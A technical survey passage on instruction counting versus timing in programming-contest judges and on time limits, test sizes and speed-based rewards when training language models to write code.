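Most of this variation disappears if the judge counts the instructions a program executes instead of timing it. An instruction is a single basic processor command, such as adding two numbers. A slower clock or other work on the same machine delays the instructions but barely changes their number. The Polish Olympiad in Informatics, a national contest for school students, has used such counts since the 2011/12 school year.

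### The Polish Olympiad's trial

The olympiad's problem-setters used to have no way to run their reference solutions on the judging machines, so they wrote down how to choose the time limits. An operator then set the limits while uploading the problem, usually shortly before the contest. Sometimes the setter's requirements were impossible to meet, and the hurried changes led to mistakes. To address this, Acedański (2009), a member of the olympiad's technical team, proposed instruction counting in a master's thesis, *Wykorzystanie sprzętowych liczników zdarzeń do oceny wydajności algorytmów*.

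Acedański regraded about 4,170 programs from the contest's first stage, which was held in autumn 2008 and had five tasks worth 100 points each. He graded them with the official set-up, with a slightly newer compiler, on a different machine, and by instruction count. For the instruction count, he assumed a processor that executes exactly 4 billion instructions a second, so a program that executes 8 billion instructions counts as taking two seconds on any machine. He reset the limits for each set-up, following the setters' notes.

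| Change | Correlation of total scores | Lowest correlation on one task | Changes in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer compiler | 0.9996 | 0.9880 | None above 25 points |
| Different machine | 0.9990 | 0.9774 | Three of about 50 points, the rest at most 35 |
| Instruction count instead of time | 0.9981 | 0.9698 | Ten above 35 points |

In their summary of the trial, Dietrich and Kostka say the correlations stayed above 0.998, which is true of total scores but not of every task. Total scores ranged from 0 to 500, so a few changed verdicts barely affect the correlation. On one easy task, nearly every program scored either 0 or 100 under any method.

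The lowest correlations came from the Fire Brigade task, where scores moved in both directions. Some programs that searched a tree rose from about 40 points to between 80 and 90. Others lost 30 to 40 points because they fell back on brute force in a simple loop. A processor runs such a loop at many instructions per second, so counting instructions penalizes it more than measuring time does. On the different machine, which had a much larger cache, each group's scores moved in the same direction as under instruction counting. Acedański concluded that instruction counting behaves like a real processor with an enormous cache.

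On another task, counting instructions corrected a mistake. The setter's intended solution jumped around in memory so much that the olympiad's machine executed only 213 million of its instructions a second. The judges, unaware of this, had set limits of up to 240 seconds, and six programs with much slower algorithms scored close to full marks. When Acedański counted instructions instead, those programs lost 30 to 60 points, because memory delays no longer made the intended solution look slow.

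The olympiad introduced instruction counting gradually, first using it officially in the 2011 final, which had fewer than 100 contestants. The judges ran every submission under both methods and awarded the higher of the two scores, so the new method could not lower anyone's score. In 2011/12 instruction counting became the only method in all three stages.

### How sio2jail counts

The olympiad's first official tool, oitimetool, inserted counting code into a program while it ran. In 2018 the olympiad replaced it with sio2jail, which uses counters built into the processor. *SIO2Jail* (Wachulec, Dudkiewicz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the new tool works.

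Sio2jail creates a separate process for the submission and holds it back until the counter is ready. It sets up the counter through perf, a part of Linux that gives access to the processor's event counts. The count starts when the submission starts and includes only instructions in user space, meaning the program's own code and libraries but not the work the operating system does for it. Sio2jail also sets perf to send a signal when the count reaches the limit. When the signal arrives, sio2jail reads the counter and stops the program if the count is over the limit.

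Contestants still see a time in seconds. The developers supply a test program that ran for exactly one second on a reference machine, and its instruction count sets the exchange rate:

reported seconds = instructions executed by the submission / instructions executed by the one-second program

Wachulec and colleagues compared sio2jail with the older oitimetool in about 500,000 runs of submissions from earlier contests. The two instruction counts were almost identical in nearly all valid runs, and judging was about five times faster with sio2jail. The largest differences came from instructions that repeat one operation many times, for example to fill or copy a block of memory. Oitimetool counted every repetition, while the processor's counter counts the whole instruction once.

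Such programs were rare among the olympiad's submissions, but the difference could matter for some worst-case tests. The slow Backspace program, for example, clears a large array for each of 100,000 cases. If the compiler implements each clearing as one repeating instruction, sio2jail counts only 100,000 instructions for this work. The program could then fail only under a separate limit on real time.

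### What the olympiad gained and gave up

A program near the limit now gets the same verdict when the judges run it again, unless it uses random numbers or reads the clock. Judges can also run several submissions at once on one machine, even though this made some programs almost 20% slower in Mareš's timing experiments. They can use rented or mismatched machines and replace them without recalculating old limits. Problem-setters can choose the final limit on their own computers, and contestants can measure their programs the same way at home. An undated notice to contestants, *Notes about Exectime facilities*, describes a similar arrangement at a contest that experimented with instruction counting and installed parts of the grading system on the contestants' workstations.

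The limits carry over to another machine only if the compiler stays the same. In Acedański's trial, the small compiler update alone gave almost a hundred programs 10 more points on Fire Brigade.

The main drawback of counting instructions is that the count leaves out the extra time slow memory accesses take. Acedański timed three C programs that each write 100 million bytes into a table. The first writes to a square table row by row, in the order the computer stores it. The second writes to the same table column by column, and the third writes column by column to a table with a million short rows.

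| Program | Core 2 Duo, 1.8 GHz, 2 MB cache | Xeon, 2.0 GHz, 6 MB cache | Celeron, 3.06 GHz, 256 KB cache | By instruction count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square table, by row | 0.05 s | 0.11 s | 0.08 s | 0.13 s |
| Square table, by column | 0.81 s | 0.97 s | 11.98 s | 0.13 s |
| Million short rows, by column | 3.85 s | 3.76 s | 5.56 s | 0.13 s |

These processors date from 2006 to 2008, so the exact times are out of date, but programs that use the cache badly are still slower. On the Celeron, the second program takes 150 times as long as the first, and an instruction count doesn't show the difference. Counting instructions suits an olympiad that wants to reward good algorithms on any hardware, but a developer who wants a model to write fast programs would lose useful information.

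All instructions also count equally, so a division adds no more to the total than an addition. In principle, contestants could therefore benefit from writing programs with fewer but slower instructions, a possibility Marine7 (2018) raised in the Codeforces post *How to take advantage of Equal execution time per instruction*.

Like judges who limit CPU time, the olympiad also still needs a limit on real time for programs that sleep or hang.

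Two other Polish contests, the national collegiate championship and Algorithmic Engagements, the country's largest open contest, decided against the method. According to Dietrich and Kostka, the organizers thought that their contestants and problem-setters had enough experience with ordinary timing and would gain little from the change. Dietrich and Kostka, who help run Polish contests, report that the method has worked well for over a decade. They cite only one comparison of scores, the 2008 trial, so there is good evidence that the method is practical but less evidence of how many verdicts it changes today.

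Some benchmarks for model-written code also count instructions, as Chambon and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work. Others measure time and treat the running time of a program stopped at the limit as unknown but longer than the limit. Chambon and colleagues decided against using instruction counts as a training reward because the counts diverge from real running time. However, tools for counting instructions are easy to get, such as evalplus' *Cirron*, which uses perf to count the instructions that a piece of Python code executes.

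### Scaling by one number

A judge that measures seconds has to recalibrate when its machines change. The most reliable method is to rerun the reference solutions and calculate a new limit from their times, as Kattis can do automatically. A quicker method is to multiply all the times by the same number.

Codeforces doubles the measured times for problem packages that date from before a server upgrade. A program that takes 400 milliseconds is shown as taking 800, and the verdict depends on the doubled figure. Under a 2-second limit, a program must therefore finish within 1 second on the new servers. Doubling preserves every old verdict only if the new servers run every program twice as fast as the old ones.

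In practice the speed-up varies between programs, but a wide gap between good and slow solutions leaves room for that. Suppose every good program took at most half the old limit and every slow one at least one and a half times the limit, as the newer Kattis rule requires of the reference solutions. The judge then multiplies the limit by m for the new machine. If r is a program's new time divided by its old time, all the verdicts stay the same as long as

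r ≤ 2m for every good program, and r > m/1.5 for every slow one.

For example, an intended solution might take 0.9 seconds and a too-slow reference 5.4 seconds, with a limit of 2 seconds. On a new machine, the intended solution takes 1.9 times as long and the too-slow reference 2.2 times as long, or 1.7 and 11.9 seconds. With m = 2, the limit becomes 4 seconds, which still separates the two programs, so one multiplier is enough.

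Acedański's table programs show how this can fail. On the Xeon, a 2-second limit accepts the first two, which take 0.11 and 0.97 seconds, and rejects the third, which takes 3.76. This limit satisfies the Kattis margins. On the Celeron, the values of r are 0.73, 12.4 and 1.5. A judge who measured only the first program would conclude that the Celeron was faster and shorten the limit to about 1.5 seconds. The second program, which takes 12 seconds on the Celeron, would then time out. But any limit long enough to accept it would also accept the third program, which takes only 5.6 seconds, so no single limit on the Celeron can reproduce the Xeon's verdicts.

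The example is extreme because all three programs take the same number of steps and differ only in how they use memory. A program that takes n² steps would still be far slower on a large test than one that takes n log n. The danger is greatest where the gap was already narrow, or where the program used for calibration fits in the cache and the contestants' programs do not.

### Correcting with a slope and an intercept

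A multiplier also fails when part of the measured time is a fixed overhead, such as the time needed to start the program. A straight line can correct for both:

new time = slope × old time + intercept

Suppose the slope is 1.1 and the intercept is 0.05 seconds. A test that took 2 seconds now takes 2.25, and one that took 0.05 seconds now takes 0.105. The long test gives a multiplier of 1.125, which predicts only 0.056 seconds for the short one. The short test gives a multiplier of 2.1, which predicts 4.2 seconds for the long one. A multiplier from long tests is therefore good enough for an ordinary contest limit, but not for a reward that compares programs on short tests.

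Chambon and colleagues needed such a correction because their reward ranks a model's program against human solutions. Their dataset has 176,249 human solutions with stored running times, and rerunning all of them for each new program would take far too much computation. But the speed of their execution service drifted, so a program could rank better or worse depending on when they ran it. They fitted a slope and an intercept to convert the stored times to the service's current speed. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order.

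Applying the same increasing linear function to every time in a list preserves their order, so it can't change the list's rank correlation with another list. The correction must therefore have changed the order of some times, as it could by using separate lines for different problems or periods.

The method worked for drift within one service, but attempts to convert times from the local sandbox did not work. In a small comparison on three problems, Chambon and colleagues ranked model-written programs against human ones, where 0% was again the fastest. When they timed both on the isolated service, the average rank was 44.1%. They got a similar result when they used corrected stored times for the human solutions. But when they timed the model's programs in the local sandbox and converted those times, the average ranged from 20.9% to 68.6%, depending on the formula. Before using such a correction,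 a developer should test it on programs left out of the fit.

### Limits for a borrowed dataset

A developer who copies problems from a contest website can keep the original time limit, scale it, or set a new one.

Keeping the limit is reasonable if the new machine is about as fast as the old one, the programs are in a language the judges allowed for, and large tests leave a wide gap between fast and slow programs. It is riskiest for tests that good programs finish only just in time. When Acedański moved one olympiad task to a different machine, the scores of more than 40 programs fell from about 20 points to about 10 because they missed a 1-second limit on one small test. If the dataset has only small tests, neither keeping nor scaling the limit will catch many slow programs.

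Scaling a time limit requires running times from both machines. The developer can't usually run programs on the original judge, but some contest sites display the running times of old submissions. The developer can rerun a sample of those submissions on the new machine and divide each new time by the displayed one. The median ratio is a sensible multiplier if the ratios are similar, but a wide spread suggests that no single multiplier will be accurate. On Codeforces, the developer also has to check whether the displayed times are doubled.

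Setting a new limit takes the most work but relies least on assumptions about the machine. The developer runs known accepted and known too-slow submissions on all the tests and, for each language, puts the limit between the two groups' times. Contest judges usually double the time of their own slowest good solution to leave room for contestants. Doubling the slowest accepted submission's time can set the limit too high, because accepted submissions include some that already used most of that room. Suppose the original limit was 2 seconds, the slowest accepted submission took 1.9, and the new machine is half as fast. That submission now takes 3.8 seconds, and doubling it would give a limit of 7.6, although the equivalent of the old limit is 4. A small margin above the slowest accepted time is enough, after checking that this submission is not an outlier.

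Too-slow submissions can be hard to identify. CodeContests, for example, labels human submissions only as correct or incorrect. A developer can run the incorrect ones with a very generous time limit and look for those that print the right answer on every test. Many of these were probably rejected for being too slow, though some may have used too much memory or failed a test that the dataset lacks.

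Dataset makers often discard accepted submissions that fail when run again. If they do this before resetting the time limit, they lose the programs that would have shown the limit was too short. If accepted submissions and those rejected as too slow take about equally long on the new machine, the developer needs larger tests or has to leave the problem out of any reward that depends on speed.

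## Training experiments with stronger tests and timed rewards

A developer may make training sensitive to running time to reject programs whose algorithm is too slow, as a contest judge does. This requires large tests and an ordinary time limit, and experiments with this aim mostly change the tests. A developer may instead want to reward the fastest of several good programs, which also requires accurate timing, and experiments with this aim change the reward.

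### Better tests for the same problems

He et al. trained the small open model Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with the TACO tests and once with their own HardTests. Both runs used GRPO with an ordinary pass/fail reward. They took the best saved version of the model from the first 100 training steps of each run and had it write C++ programs for 105 LiveCodeBench problems. They measured pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@10, the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

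Pass@1 was 38.48% before training. It fell to 36.95% after training with the TACO tests and rose to 39.42% after training with HardTests. Pass@10 rose from 56.19% (59 problems) to 57.14% (60 problems) with TACO and to 64.76% (68 problems) with HardTests.

With only 105 problems and one run per test suite, some of this difference may be luck. Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the benchmark is noisy. They fine-tuned the same model on its own answers to 4,989 problems, using only answers that passed HardTests, only answers that failed, or a random mix. Pass@1 was 36.00% with the passing answers, 34.00% with the failing ones, and 32.75% with the mix, which should have scored between the other two.

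The comparison with TACO also can't isolate the effect of the large tests, because HardTests catches more wrong programs as well as more slow ones, and it rejects fewer correct ones.

Two other teams ran similar comparisons. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with either TACO tests or their own, and Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with either the CodeContests tests or their replacements. The table gives the models' pass@1 on LiveCodeBench.

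| Experiment | Before this training | Older tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 105 problems | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Fu and colleagues, all problems | 54.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |
| Fu and colleagues, hard problems | 21.5% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems | not given | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, hard problems | not given | 32.9% | 34.0% |

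The new tests gave better results every time, but by small margins, and neither of the two additional experiments is a clean comparison. Fu and colleagues removed the problems that the model never solved separately for each test suite, keeping 3,000 each time, so the two runs may have used different problems. They also used only 16 randomly chosen tests per problem, out of an average of 86. If only one of 86 tests fails a slow algorithm, a random 16 will include that test just 19% of the time.

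Wang and colleagues say they used the same problems for both datasets, but they describe the new training set as the problems on which their tests were reliable. If both runs used only those problems, the selection favored the new tests, and if only one run did, the runs differed in their problems as well as their tests.

All these results are overall scores. They don't show whether the trained models wrote fewer slow programs.

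### Changing only the size of the tests

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) varied only the size of the tests. They trained separate copies of a model on the CodeContests+ problems and rewarded a program if it passed every test with an input shorter than a cutoff. The cutoff was 100 characters for one copy, 1,000 for another, and so on up to a million. One further copy had no cutoff, so its programs had to pass all the tests. A list of 100 characters holds about 14 six-digit numbers, so almost any slow algorithm passes, while a list of a million characters holds about 143,000.

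They then ran all the copies' programs on the full LiveCodeBench tests. Most of these tests are short, but some on the hard problems are demanding enough that slow programs fail them. On the hard problems, programs from copies trained with only small tests ran out of time or memory more often, while those from copies trained with large tests more often gave wrong answers or crashed. The share of programs that passed was nearly the same for every copy.

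The likely reason is that these problems are at the limit of the model's ability. If it can't reliably write the fast algorithm, it can submit brute force and time out, or attempt the fast algorithm and make a mistake. Large tests shift its failures from timeouts to mistakes. In support of this, a weaker 7-billion-parameter model already showed the trade-off on medium problems. The trade-off also appeared when the larger model could generate big inputs and time its own program on them before submitting.

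Zheng and colleagues checked how many of the programs that ran out of time or memory were also wrong. They reran these programs with 100 times the time limit, and between 16% and 40% passed every test. They had a language model assess the ones that still did not finish, and checked the disputed cases by hand. Altogether, 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures were incorrect programs, but the trade-off remained after the researchers relabelled them.

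They also compared training on the original CodeContests tests with training on CodeContests+. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.9% of the programs ran out of time or memory after training on the original tests, and 15.8% after training on the new ones, even though the original dataset has more tests per problem. This is evidence that training without large tests produces more slow programs. The new tests also follow the problems' rules more reliably, so the size of the tests may not explain the whole difference. However, the experiment with cutoffs supports the same conclusion.

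Large tests therefore achieved the first aim without making the model solve more problems. Zheng and colleagues found that they could push the model further in the same direction without more training. They took the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of a copy trained with strict tests and one trained with loose tests, and calculated:

new weights = strict weights + s × (strict weights − loose weights)

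With s = 1, the new model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict model's on 141 medium and hard problems that both solved, and 1.30 times as fast on problems where the strict model's program took more than a second. But the share of programs that passed stayed nearly constant only up to about s = 0.5, and extreme values of s produced many malformed answers. The speed comparison leaves out any problems that only the strict model solved.

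### Three places to add speed

Chambon and colleagues pursued the second aim, training models to write programs that are fast by human standards. They used the 1,302 DMC-Optim problems whose tests differ enough in running time, 1,000 for training and 302 for testing. They measured results by percentile pass rate. For example, p50 is the share of generated programs that are correct and rank in the fastest 50% of human solutions to the same problem, while p30 and p10 require a rank in the fastest 30% and 10%.

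A program counts as correct here if it passes the correctness tests and gives no wrong answer on the tests meant to take longer. Timeouts on those longer tests don't count against it, so some slow positives count as correct. A program that ranks in the slower half of human solutions fails p50, even if a contest would accept it. Neither correctness nor p50 therefore measures how often a model chooses an algorithm that is too slow.

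Speed can enter the reward at three points:

- Before the run, the developer chooses which tests count, for example those on which human solutions take less than 2 seconds on average.
- During the run, the developer sets a time limit, either the same for all tests or based on human times.
- After the run, the developer ranks the program's times against those of human solutions and rewards it if its average rank is good enough.

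The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B after 10,000 training steps, except for one run that stopped at 5,000. The first two rows use ordinary pass/fail rewards, and the next two give correct programs higher rewards for lower average times in seconds.

| Reward | Correct | p50 | p30 | p10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% | 1.9% |
| Pass/fail, added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
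| Average time, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Average time, added tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Before: tests under 0.1 s on average | 46.7% | 20.2% | 9.2% | 2.5% |
| Before: tests under 2 s on average | 46.9% | 29.2% | 17.4% | 5.7% |
| During: 2 s limit | 46.6% | 22.1% | 10.6% | 3.4% |
| During: 0.5 s limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| During: limit from the fastest 30% on each test (5,000 steps) | 31.0% | 19.4% | 10.8% | 3.9% |
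| During: limit from the best 80% of human programs | 45.0% | 29.3% | 17.7% | 6.0% |
| After: average rank in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% | 6.0% |

The added tests alone raised p50 by 2.6 points, mostly because more programs were correct. The share of correct programs that were in the faster half of human solutions was 41% with the original tests, 44% with the added tests, and 68% with ranking.

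Rewarding the average time did little on the original tests, which are too short to separate programs by speed. On the added tests, it gained 1.1 points at p50 over pass/fail training but lowered correctness by 3.8 points.

A 2-second limit, normal for a contest, also changed little, because most of the tests take far less than 2 seconds. The limit had to fall to half a second before faster programs gained an advantage. A contest judge might consider that too strict, but it suits the second aim.

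Time limits set separately for each test from the fastest human times reduced correctness the most, by 17% to 27% compared with another run at the same stage. One person's program may be the fastest on long lists and another's on short ones, so perhaps no single human program meets all the limits. In many groups, no program earned any reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Chambon and colleagues stopped these runs halfway because training had become too slow.

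Limits based on whole human programs avoid this problem. The developer selects the best 80% of human programs by average rank, then sets each test's limit to the longest time any of them took on that test, so every selected program meets every limit. With these limits, correctness stayed close to that of the other runs.

Ranking works only if the tests can separate programs by speed. When Chambon and colleagues used ranking on problems whose tests have similar running times, p30 after 5,000 steps was 43.5% lower than with the problems they had selected.

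### Keeping fast but wrong programs from earning reward

A reward for speed can encourage a model to write programs that finish quickly because they do the wrong thing. Chambon and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 7B to try several ways of combining correctness with the ranking.

| How the reward combines the two | Correct | p50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only if correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% |
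| Some reward if correct, more if also in the fastest 30% | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Some reward if correct, rising continuously with rank | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Separate rewards for correctness and speed, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Correctness and speed as separate training tasks | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Speed only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The speed reward that worked best gave a correct but slow program the same reward as a wrong one. A continuous reward did worse, probably because every small timing error changes it. With a threshold, as with a contest time limit, timing errors matter only when the program's running time is close to the limit.

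Adding separate rewards did badly because a wrong program could still earn points for speed. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used an additive reward of this kind. Their model receives a program and its measured performance, writes an improved version, and repeats the process. The reward has parts for format, correctness and speed, and the speed part is

tanh((old time − new time) / old time)

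which can range from −1 to about 0.76. For correctness, the model gets 1 for repairing a wrong program and −0.5 for leaving it wrong. If the two parts have equal weight, a new program that is still wrong but finishes almost instantly scores 0.26. One that is correct but many times slower than the old program scores about 0. Training would then prefer the fast wrong program.

Even so, training with this reward improved the model overall. On 300 problems, the small model Qwen 2.5 3B solved 28% before training and 62% after training and ten rounds of improvement. On average, its programs matched or beat the speed of 12% of human solutions before and 45% after. But Du and colleagues also found that the number of programs slower than every human solution rose from 1 (0.33%) to 22 (7.33%). The trained model's higher solve rate explains only a small part of this increase, because the share among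 solved problems also rose, from about 1% to 12%. The number of programs faster than every human solution rose from 2 to 24. An average can therefore improve while more of the programs become very slow, which would matter to a developer with the first aim.

Chambon and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, while still subtracting the mean, partly because the division gives extra weight to a single reward that differs only because of a timing error. When one program in a group of eight gets a different reward from the rest, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 66% of the total for an evenly split group if the division is kept, and 44% if it is removed. Larger training batches, which average out more of the noise, raised p50 by up to 35%.

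### Larger models and harder problems

The gains in speed also appeared in two models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 32B and Meta's code model CWM. The last row for each model is for training with a reward scheme that gives partial reward to correct programs and more to those that rank higher.

| Model and reward | Correct | p50 | p30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, pass/fail, original tests | 54.8% | 21.1% | 9.4% |
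| Qwen 2.5 32B, pass/fail, added tests | 60.0% | 28.7% | 14.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, rank in the fastest 30% | 55.7% | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, partial reward | 59.3% | 37.6% | 22.8% |
| CWM 32B, pass/fail, original tests | 69.8% | 30.7% | 13.7% |
| CWM 32B, pass/fail, added tests | 71.5% | 35.6% | 17.1% |
| CWM 32B, rank in the fastest 30% | 70.2% | 50.4% | 30.9% |
| CWM 32B, partial reward | 71.2% | 49.0% | 29.9% |

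Ranking preserved correctness compared with training on the original tests, as Chambon and colleagues conclude, but it left Qwen 2.5 32B 4.3 points less correct than pass/fail training on the same added tests. Partial reward avoided most of that loss and scored only 2 points below ranking at p50, so it may be the better choice for a developer who cares about both correctness and speed.

*RLPF* (2026) reports a similar result with Qwen3-32B, using another method that rewards measured performance. Correctness was similar to that of correctness-only training, and about 85% of the correct programs ran faster than the baseline.

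On LiveCodeBench, CWM's correctness fell from 56.4% with the original tests to 53.9% with ranking. Nearly all of the loss was on hard problems, where correctness fell from 29.8% to 25.8%. Pass/fail training on the added tests alone lowered that figure to 26.9%, so ranking accounted for only 1.1 points of the drop.

This fits the trade-off that Zheng and colleagues found. After training with larger tests, there were more wrong answers on hard problems, but a drop in timeouts made up for them. Chambon and colleagues measured correctness on LiveCodeBench without a time limit, so avoiding timeouts could not improve a model's score there. The two results therefore contradict each other less than the claim of preserved correctness suggests.

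The speed gain was much clearer than the loss. For each problem, Chambon and colleagues sampled 20 programs from each model and compared the median-speed correct program from each. The model trained with ranking was faster in 82.9% of these comparisons, excluding ties. When they compared each model's fastest correct program instead, the ranking-trained model was faster in 66.3%. Sampling many programs from an ordinary model and keeping the fastest therefore recovers only part of the benefit.

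### Uncertainty and cost

Repeating a training run with the same model and settings gives slightly different results. Chambon and colleagues estimated a 95% margin of 1.4 points for p50 on a single run of either CWM or Qwen 2.5 7B. The margin for a difference between two runs is √2 times as large, or about 2 points. CWM's gains of 19.7 points over training on the original tests and 14.8 points over pass/fail training on the added tests are both far larger than that.

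The differences between the best methods are much less certain. On the 7B model, the reward for ranking in the fastest 30% beat the choice of tests under 2 seconds by 2.1 points and the half-second limit by 1.9. The researchers also picked the most promising settings using results on the same 302 test problems, which slightly favors the winners. There is strong evidence that timed rewards can work, but weak evidence that ranking is better than a well-chosen time limit.

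The choice of test problems also adds uncertainty. For CWM, this margin of error was about 4.3 points with 302 problems. It would be about 7 points with 105 problems, the number He and colleagues used. Comparing two models on the same problems reduces the margin, but the 2.5-point difference in pass@1 between HardTests and TACO is still small.

Training with the added tests took about 25% longer than with the original ones, mostly because there were more and longer tests to run. Ranking the results changed the total time by less than 5%. Even when Chambon and colleagues stopped the 7B ranking run after 7,000 steps to allow for the extra time, p30 was 17.6%, compared with 7.7% after 10,000 steps on the original tests. Correctness was about equal.

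These figures don't include preparation. Before training began, Chambon and colleagues generated more than 350,000 tests meant to take longer to run, and tried them on many solutions written by people. Each training run of the 32B model then used 256 high-end processors for about a day and a half.

### Faster and slower evaluation machines

A model that learned to write fast programs on one machine might lose its advantage on another. Chambon and colleagues simulated a change of machine for CWM by rescaling the stored times of the human solutions with a slope and an intercept, as in their correction for drift, and leaving the times of the model's programs unchanged. For example, doubling the human times makes the model's programs look as if they ran on a machine twice as fast.

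The order of the training methods stayed mostly the same throughout. When the simulated machine was much faster, even ordinary programs ranked well, so training with ranking had less of an advantage. At p50, the advantage was still about 15% over training on the original tests and 7% over pass/fail training on the added ones. At p10, these advantages were 50% to 60% and 30% to 35%. When the machine was slower, the advantage over training on the original tests grew to between 100% and 200%, depending on the measure, because only programs with time to spare can still rank well after a slowdown.

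The simulation changed only the evaluation, so it doesn't show what happens when a model trains on a slow or unstable machine. It also applied the same slope and intercept to every human solution, but on a real machine, a program that uses the cache badly may slow down much more than others, as Acedański's table programs did.

### What the models learned to change

To find out how CWM's programs had become faster, Chambon and colleagues compared the ranking-trained model with the model trained on the original tests, using the fastest of each model's 20 programs for each test problem. On 224 of the 302 problems, both models had a correct program and the speeds differed by at least 1%. The ranking-trained model's program was faster on 200 of those 224 problems.

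The researchers then showed the pairs to another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, without saying which program was faster. It had to pick the faster program and classify the main difference. They asked it ten times about each pair and kept 174 pairs on which it picked correctly at least three times.

| Main reason the ranking-trained model won | Share of classified pairs |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | 47% |
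| Other savings by a constant factor, such as stopping a loop early | 34% |
| Improvement within the same algorithm | 6% |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% |
| Better data structure | 2% |
| Different algorithm | 1% |

Asked separately about growth rates, GPT-OSS judged that the ranking-trained model had won with better complexity in 13% of the pairs. Most of what the model learned therefore serves the second aim. Reading the input in one go may halve a Python program's running time, but an n² program will still be too slow on a list of 200,000 numbers.

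The 13% may understate the change in a typical program. The researchers compared only the fastest of 20 programs, which gave the ordinary model 20 chances to find a good algorithm. They also left out the pairs that GPT-OSS couldn't classify, and input handling is easier to spot than a subtle change of algorithm. GPT-OSS picked the faster program only 68% of the time, but a check by hand found that its complexity labels were right for 94.8% of the classified pairs.

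People were still better at finding efficient algorithms. The fastest human solution beat the ranking-trained model on 153 of 227 problems. Human solutions beat the ordinary model's with better complexity in 22% of the classified pairs, while the ranking-trained model's solutions did so in 13%.

Zheng and colleagues found a different mix of speed-ups when they compared their extended model with the one trained on strict tests. A language model attributed 47.9% of the speed-ups to better algorithms or data structures and 32.7% to input, output or constant factors. Their rewards had depended only on whether programs passed larger tests, and reading input faster rarely changes that result. That could explain the difference, but the two teams also used different problems and categories.

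As a side effect of rewarding speed, the trained models tended to leave out classes and other wrapper code that slows a program slightly but lets other software call it. Chambon and colleagues avoided the problem on LiveCodeBench by running each submission as a complete program that reads input and prints output. A developer who wants code that fits into a larger system would have to test during training that other software can call it.

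## Reports from training systems: timeouts, retries and discarded samples

Developers who train models on code must decide in advance how to interpret a timeout, because nobody can examine each program during training. Published reports describe the time limits that developers chose, the faults they found and the rules they adopted. Few reports compare training runs that differ only in how they handle timeouts, so they are better evidence of how often such faults occur than of how much harm they do.

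### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

*Magistral* (2025), a report on the first reasoning model from the company Mistral, describes a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A program's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. The developers later rescale these advantages over a larger batch.

Suppose four programs in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.5, so each correct program has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If a busy machine makes one correct program time out, the mean falls to 0.375. That program's advantage becomes −0.375, the same as for the wrong programs. The advantage of each of the other three correct programs rises to +0.625.

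On a hard problem, the only correct program in a group of eight may time out. Its advantage should have been +0.875, but all eight rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Standard GRPO gives a rare success even more weight. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Explore More, Drift Less* that if k of n attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((n − k)/k). With eight attempts, that is 1 if four succeed and 2.65 if only one does.

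Weak tests cause the reverse error by rewarding slow programs as much as fast ones. If one brute-force program passes and the other seven are wrong, the one that passes gets +0.875. Without large tests, training therefore reinforces brute force most strongly on problems where the model can't yet find the intended algorithm.

Partial credit makes a single false timeout less harmful. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them, and rewards each program for the share of tests it passes. With 20 tests, one false timeout lowers the reward by 0.05 instead of reducing it to zero. But a brute-force program that fails only two large tests still gets 0.9, so partial credit also weakens the penalty for slow algorithms.

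### Time limits and the choice of tests

Mistral's developers ran each program on 20 randomly chosen tests, allowing 4 seconds and 300 megabytes of memory per test. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses all of a problem's tests and sets the limit at three times a known solution's running time, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30. This resembles the contest rule, but the minimum overrides the multiplier when the known solution takes less than 3.3 seconds. If the known solution takes 0.1 seconds, the limit is 100 times its running time.

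The table shows how long a list an n² program could process within each limit, at 10^8 steps a second.

| Limit per test | Where it applies | Longest list for an n² program |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Many contest problems | 14,000 |
| 4 s | *Magistral* | 20,000 |
| 10 s | *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward*, minimum | 32,000 |
| 15 s | NousCoder-14B | 39,000 |
| 30 s | *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward*, maximum | 55,000 |

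The program takes one second on a list of 10,000 items and passes under all of these limits, but it fails under all of them on a list of 200,000. For such a slow algorithm, the size of the tests therefore matters more than whether the limit is 4 seconds or 30.

Random selection can leave out the few tests large enough to stop a slow program. Fu and colleagues also took this risk when they used 16 tests per problem. Mistral's developers used the same 20 tests for every program in a group, which keeps the comparison within the group fair, but slow programs earn full reward if none of those tests is large enough. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report on another reasoning model, describes running up to 15 tests per problem, which carries the same risk unless the developers make sure to keep the largest tests.

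*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to rewrite C++ programs so that they run faster. A rewritten program has to pass all the tests, and its reward is then the original program's running time divided by its own. The developers measure both times on the problem's largest test with gem5, a simulator that reports the same number of processor clock ticks on every run. They stop a program and give it zero reward if it uses more than three times the original's ticks. Because they count simulated ticks, a busy machine can't cause a false timeout. The largest test may still miss a slow algorithm if the test's structure is easy.

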